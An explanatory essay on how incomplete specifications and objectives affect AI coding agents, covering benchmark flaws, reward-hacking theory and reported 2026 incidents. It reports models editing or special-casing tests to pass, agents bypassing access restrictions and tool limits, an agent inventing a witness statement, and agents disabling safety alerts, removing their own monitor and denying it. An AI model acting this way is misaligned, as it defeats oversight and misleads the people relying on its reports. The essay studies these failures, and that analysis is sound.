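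Such tests are incomplete specifications, in that they reject programs the person would accept. Understanding what users want does not help a model guess the name `get_annotation`, though having seen the finished project does. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a guess that the parameter was added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

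Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or descriptions. A high score on this test can therefore come from good judgement about what a request leaves out or from memory of what the programmers did, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

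OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict or required unstated features, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The reviewers considered a gap in a task's description reasonable if a model could resolve it by studying nearby code and the project's conventions.

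OpenAI's explanation for the faults is that programmers wrote these reports and changes while working together, often discussing them at length. They never put the full requirement into the description because they could settle the rest by talking. An agent that sees only the description has to work out what they decided in those discussions.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Tests can also be unsound, accepting programs that the person would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this by asking maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models. About nine-tenths of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and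 they were not told which changes came from an AI.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' results by that figure. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still have been rejected. The reasons ranged from poor style and ignoring the project's conventions to breaking other parts of the program or failing to fix the reported problem.

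The projects had once accepted all 47 of these changes, but current maintainers would have accepted 68% of them. Even among the people who own a project, what counts as acceptable depends on who is judging and when. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error for the models don't include this uncertainty.

METR points out that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a maintainer comments, and that better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that code can pass tests without being what a maintainer wants, but poor evidence of how often today's models fail to satisfy a maintainer.

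Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which has 150 tasks from 36 projects. The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. Maintainers wrote criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

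In one task, the agent had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings in a standard way, and use it for every warning in the program. One warning is several lines long, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed its first line with the new function and the other lines directly, as the old code had done. The user sees the same text either way, but the change failed a blocker. If somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of this warning would go there. No test of what the program currently prints could detect this problem, and an experienced programmer might well have foreseen it.

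*FrontierCode 2.0*, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some criteria concern thoroughness, so if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

The share of the model's changes that pass every blocker must be at least as high as its average score of 45.5%, and could be much higher, because a change that passes every blocker still loses points for lesser faults. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse more than half of the changes.

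The effort that went into the criteria is as much evidence of the specification burden as the scores are. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, although they knew their own projects and the descriptions were short. They checked the criteria for soundness by trying to get a good score with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then for completeness by trying to write a correct solution that the criteria would reject. Cognition reports that in 80% of the tasks in the new version, the model solution differed from the change the project had made, and that reviewers often found subtle problems in the originals.

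The 40 hours overstate the burden of an ordinary request, because a benchmark needs criteria that can judge any solution automatically, while a maintainer only has to judge the solution they receive. The figure still shows how much a short request can leave to the reader, even when an expert wrote it.

### Is a detailed specification just code?

According to Cognition, models have become very good at following long and careful specifications. As an example, it quotes a task from another benchmark, which is to write a faster version of part of a network-analysis library. The request lists which features to leave out, how the tests will compare the results, and the required speed, at least 5,000 times that of the original. A natural response is to give agents more requests like this one.

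In spec-driven development, people write a document with the requirements, the main design decisions and the project's rules, and the agent works from it. Projects often keep their standing rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which agents read before they start.

Sceptics argue that a sufficiently detailed specification is itself code. Somebody has to decide every aspect of the program's behaviour that matters, and writing a document that settles them all takes the same decisions as writing the program, but in a language that gives no error messages. Parnas made a similar argument in 1985. Livshits's *The Specification Spectrum* applies it to formal specifications and argues that, for a messy real-world application, a complete specification is often much harder to write than the application, and is longer.

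The reply is that a useful document needs to contain only what the person cares about and the model would otherwise get wrong. For example, it can just say "The link works once," even though the code has to store a record of each link, mark it as used, and make sure that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

The reply holds for programs in which a short requirement calls for a complicated mechanism. It is weaker for something like the French railway's payroll, whose specification has to list every pay rate. Requests are also short partly because they leave decisions to the reader. The four words about the link leave the agent to decide whether opening the page uses up the link, and an owner who adds a sentence about mail filters is a little closer to writing the code.

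Livshits observes that programmers have always worked with gaps of this kind. When they use a library, they read a short description and assume the rest. The comparison is fair, but a library may have thousands of users who report unexpected behavior, while a password reset written by a model may only ever run at one company.

Livshits recommends partial specifications as a middle ground between a loose request and a complete specification. One example is a property that a tool checks on thousands of random inputs. The sample property for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, so a function that always returns the empty list would again pass. The property replaces two ordinary examples that would have caught this error, one of which requires 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3.

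Yang and colleagues tested what happens when people try to write down all their requirements. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 79.7%. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in about 5% of its answers. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed others more often for no obvious reason. Newer models follow long instructions better, so these exact figures are probably out of date.

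They also tried to improve a real prompt for building websites, which users of the coding tool Cursor had shared. Length is in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes:

| Version of the prompt | Length | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 431 | 44.1% |
| Only the requirements that a search found worth stating | 121 | 47.4% |
| Rewritten by OpenAI's prompt optimizer | 1,158 | 50.4% |
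| Rewritten using feedback on each requirement | 654 | 53.5% |

Longer prompts weren't reliably better. A prompt less than a third as long as the original did slightly better, and the longest version did worse than one about half its length. The researchers arrived at the best version through validation, checking the results against each requirement and revising the wording. They could do this only because they already had a list of requirements and a way to check each one.

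This is weak evidence about spec-driven development as a whole. It covers only one task and fairly short prompts, and it leaves out the hours people spend writing and updating such documents, which a fair comparison must include.

A specification can also preserve the reasons behind design choices. Burns and colleagues warn that these reasons get lost as developers stop writing code themselves, and that later teams inherit programs they can't safely change. If a document records that reset links work only once because clinics share computers, an agent later asked to make logging in easier has a reason to leave the rule alone. But if somebody changes the rule in the code without updating the document, the next agent will work from a false description and may change the code back.

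## AI agents given an objective and left to act

The owner of a new program can usually inspect and correct it before anyone relies on it. An AI agent with access to email, files and live systems changes things while it works, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Suppose the owner of the clinic website gives an agent full access to the live site and asks it to reduce the number of complaints about passwords. The agent could keep everyone logged in permanently, which would leave patient notes open on shared computers. It could use an administrator's account to change the doctors' email settings, which nobody authorized. It could also hide the complaint form, which would lower the number of complaints without helping anybody. So the objective has to cover side effects, the limits of the agent's permission and how to measure success.

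### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also considered a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

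Wiener compared machines that pursue a given objective to the literal-minded magic in old stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener worried as much about the machines' speed as about their literalness. Being able to switch a machine off is not enough if people find out too late that they should. The owner of an automated bottle factory who counted the bottles every Friday could set a flawed objective and lose only a week's production. But if people can't interrupt a machine effectively, Wiener argued, they need to make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

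### What happens to the things an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, a person cares about several quantities that compete for a limited resource, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective.

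A smaller example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the clinic website's owner lets an agent divide 16 hours of staff time a day between new features, customer support and security. Each activity is worth one point more to the owner if its hours double, and one point less if they halve:

value = log₂(features) + log₂(support) + log₂(security)

The owner forgets about security and tells the agent to maximize only the first two terms:

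| Features | Support | Security | Stated objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 1 hour | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 7.99 hours | 7.99 hours | About 1 minute | 6.0 | 0.4 |

At first the owner gains too, because security was getting more than its share of the time. After that, the agent can still raise its score slightly with each minute it takes from security. The score never rises above 6, but the value to the owner falls without limit.

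Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted quantity ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from it and improve its score. This does no great harm if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person as badly off as one cares to specify. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns, like those in the table, tend to create these conditions.

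The theorem assumes that more of every quantity is always better and always uses up some of the resource. It also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing indefinitely and that nobody changes the objective. Many requests don't meet these assumptions. An agent that builds a password reset page can stop when the page works. Improving something the request omits can also help with what it states, so an agent told to provide good customer support has a reason to prevent break-ins that would swamp the support staff. So the theorem is a strong argument against open-ended maximization, but a weaker one against incomplete requests in general.

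Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One is to forbid the agent to change anything the objective omits. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but in the example no gain is possible because features and support already share their eight hours equally. The other is to let the person revise the objective during the work. The owner could leave security out until all three activities have equal time, then stop the agent at about 7.2 points, the best possible result. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for the owner to react and doesn't obstruct the owner's corrections. Two of these conditions are close to Wiener's.

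### When is a substitute objective safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy, or substitute objective, could ever be safe to maximize. They call a proxy and the true objective hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it earns points for the attic and the bedroom, no switch from one set of rooms to another can raise its score and lower the owner's.

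But this second proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic every day, it and the owner each get one point a day. If it cleans both the attic and the kitchen on nine days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, it gets 0.9 points a day and the owner gets 1.8. The robot therefore scores higher with the plan that is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. If every policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives is indifferent between all policies. For a finite set of policies, they also proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that neither matches the true objective's ranking nor is indifferent between all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*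 (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem to exclude some very small sets. For example, if there are only two policies and the owner prefers one, a proxy that isn't indifferent can only agree completely or reverse the order.

These results show that bad behaviour could raise the score, but they don't show that an agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more practically, as doing worse on the true objective than a baseline such as typical human driving. If the baseline is the original division of staff time, the agent in the table is not hacking when it cuts security to four hours, but it is when it cuts security to two.

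### How well do people write objectives?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a person usually writes the formula for the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in the field an hour to teach an agent in a small grid world. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could drink in one corner and eat in another, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. The participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

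The goal was easy to write down as one point for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. All the available learning methods could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants added something to guide the agent. In the end, 53% had a reward whose best strategy was not the intended one in every layout. For instance, one participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best strategy under this reward was to stay at the water and never eat, collecting 0.3 points on every step.

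Most of the participants (83%) had judged how good each state was on its own, but the agent maximizes total reward. Many of the mistakes also depended on the layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked, compared with 14 when they were in opposite corners. The study covered only one artificial task, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. Even so, people with relevant training made a simple goal harder to get right by trying to help.

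People who use language models rarely write such formulas. Developers often train the models with a reward learned from human judgements. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of research from 2025, calls this the "go-to method". With a learned reward, people don't have to choose the numbers, but they may still find it hard to predict how a model will earn a high score.

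### When the tests contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the description. For example, a test might require a function that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. No correct program can pass such a test, so passing means the model cheated. In the main experiments, the instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to change the tests or tailor the code to them.

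GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one test expected a wrong result, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it could match two different answers. Like the evolved programs that exploited their scores, these solutions passed the tests without doing the task.

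On short, self-contained problems, stricter wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. The loosest version asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, and didn't say which demand came first. Much of the cheating on these problems may therefore have been a specification problem. But on the contradictory tests from real projects, stricter wording only cut cheating from 66% to 54%. Those stricter instructions explicitly covered the conflict, so the remaining cheating needs another explanation.

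Some of it may have been misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that a faulty test required, and gave "backward compatibility" as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran similar experiments with newer models, always with instructions that forbade the cheat. When agents did not know how the system accepted work, 4 of 68 cheated. When a sentence told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. The sentence didn't lift the ban, but agents seem to have treated it as permission. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had an even larger effect on most models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. The instructions were the same for every model,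 so the difference must come partly from the models.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. The visible tests for a database might check each command separately, while the hidden ones check combinations that the specification also requires. A large difference is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the agent gamed the tests, because an honest programmer can also write features that fail when combined.

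*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations on five sets of agent tasks generally became more common with successive models, until the trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison didn't equalize agents' access to the internet or to a project's history, so some of the differences may reflect how easily an agent could find the answer.

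### Explaining the incidents of 2026

When an agent does something its user would have forbidden, the instruction may have been incomplete, the agent may have misread it, or training may have taught the agent to pursue something else. Only the first is a specification problem. To find the cause, a developer can add the missing rule and repeat the task. If the agent still misbehaves, the developer can check whether it remembers the rule and understands that it applies. If it does, better wording probably won't solve the problem.

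Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident, all of which Anthropic says had minimal real-world impact. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

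Incomplete instructions could explain some of this. Perhaps nobody had told Claude which forms it could submit, or that a website was real. Claude could also have mistaken a restriction for a technical fault. But a fee or a token requirement is fairly clear evidence that access needs permission, so training that rewarded finishing the task seems at least as likely an explanation. A missing rule is a weaker explanation for the form if it was the one described in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In that case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." An agent shouldn't need to be told not to invent a sighting. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organizations involved, so outsiders can't determine which explanation is right.

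After earlier, more serious incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic had tested whether Claude misread the setting and attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation. If so, clearer signs that it wasn't in one should have stopped it. Anthropic edited a transcript to add such signs, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. This is evidence against a simple mistake about the setting. However, the models never stopped working on the exercises they had been given, so it isn't evidence that they had an unrelated goal.

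OpenAI disclosed two incidents on 20 October. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, and later denied this to the programmer. The agents were doing routine coding tasks, according to Zorz (2026) in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

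If the alerts went out through the chat app, the first instruction was incomplete because it made no exception for them. One could equally say that the agent misread it, since a sensible colleague would have known that it didn't cover security alerts. Which description is right depends on how much the writer of an instruction can reasonably expect the reader to know. The second agent may have removed the monitor by accident, or taken the request to copy code as permission. Neither would explain its false denial, unless it had lost track of what it had done. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and had not decided whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring.

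There is separate evidence that agents misbehave because they misread instructions and because of their training. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Anthropic has collected cases in which agents altered records or hid a change to code, and it treats models that pursue a motivation of their own against the user's instructions as a distinct category. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, whatever the cause.

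An agent's failure can also have several causes. The blog thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an agent that had found a faster way to train a small language model. Its operator had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the public project's instructions were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent followed the project's instructions, spending an hour finding a flaw in the barrier that blocked outside access before submitting the results. Better instructions would have removed the conflict, but the barrier was already a good reason for the agent to stop and ask.

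### Making up for what an objective leaves out

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the stated objective as evidence of the intended one. The agent considers what people with different goals would have written:

P(goal | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the clinic website's owner wrote the objective about staff time while another company was handling security. Even an owner who cares about security might then have left it out. If the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to care about security or not, it should give security half the weight of the other activities. The best division is then 6.4 hours each for features and support and 3.2 for security. This is worth 7.0 points to an owner who cares about security, about the same as the original division, and it avoids the disaster in the table.

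Booth and colleagues say their study supports this approach, because many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the method needs a realistic account of how people make mistakes, and it can't protect a quantity that the agent's model leaves out. For example, an agent that assigns zero probability to the owner caring about security will still spend no time on it. Skalse and colleagues also argue that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend checking the behaviour they produce before deployment.

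Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which can't cover every event because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and drafting takes effort. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield connected this research with AI in 2019. Incomplete contracts still work partly because people can renegotiate them, and because courts and customs supply missing terms. An agent's instructions could likewise state who decides when something unexpected happens. Zhong and colleagues tested a simple version of this by letting models hand an impossible task to a human. On the contradictory tests from real projects, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

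A contractor who exploits a gap may lose money or future work, but an agent risks neither, which weakens the comparison. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates writing rewards to the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. Renegotiation does little good if the owner doesn't know that the agent has removed a monitor. It may also come too late, as it would for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

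Developers can also explain the reasons for their instructions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

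An agent that knows the reason for a rule can handle cases the rule doesn't cover. If OpenAI's agent had known that the ban on chat messages was meant to spare colleagues from routine updates, it could have worked out that security alerts should continue. But knowing the reason also gives an agent more room to argue for exceptions. A security alert at three in the morning disturbs colleagues too, so a badly trained agent might use the same reason to silence it. A firm rule against disabling alerts leaves less room for this, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand.

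An explanation also has no effect unless training makes the model act on it. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's experiments are encouraging, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and did not separate the constitution's effect from that of the rest of the model's training.
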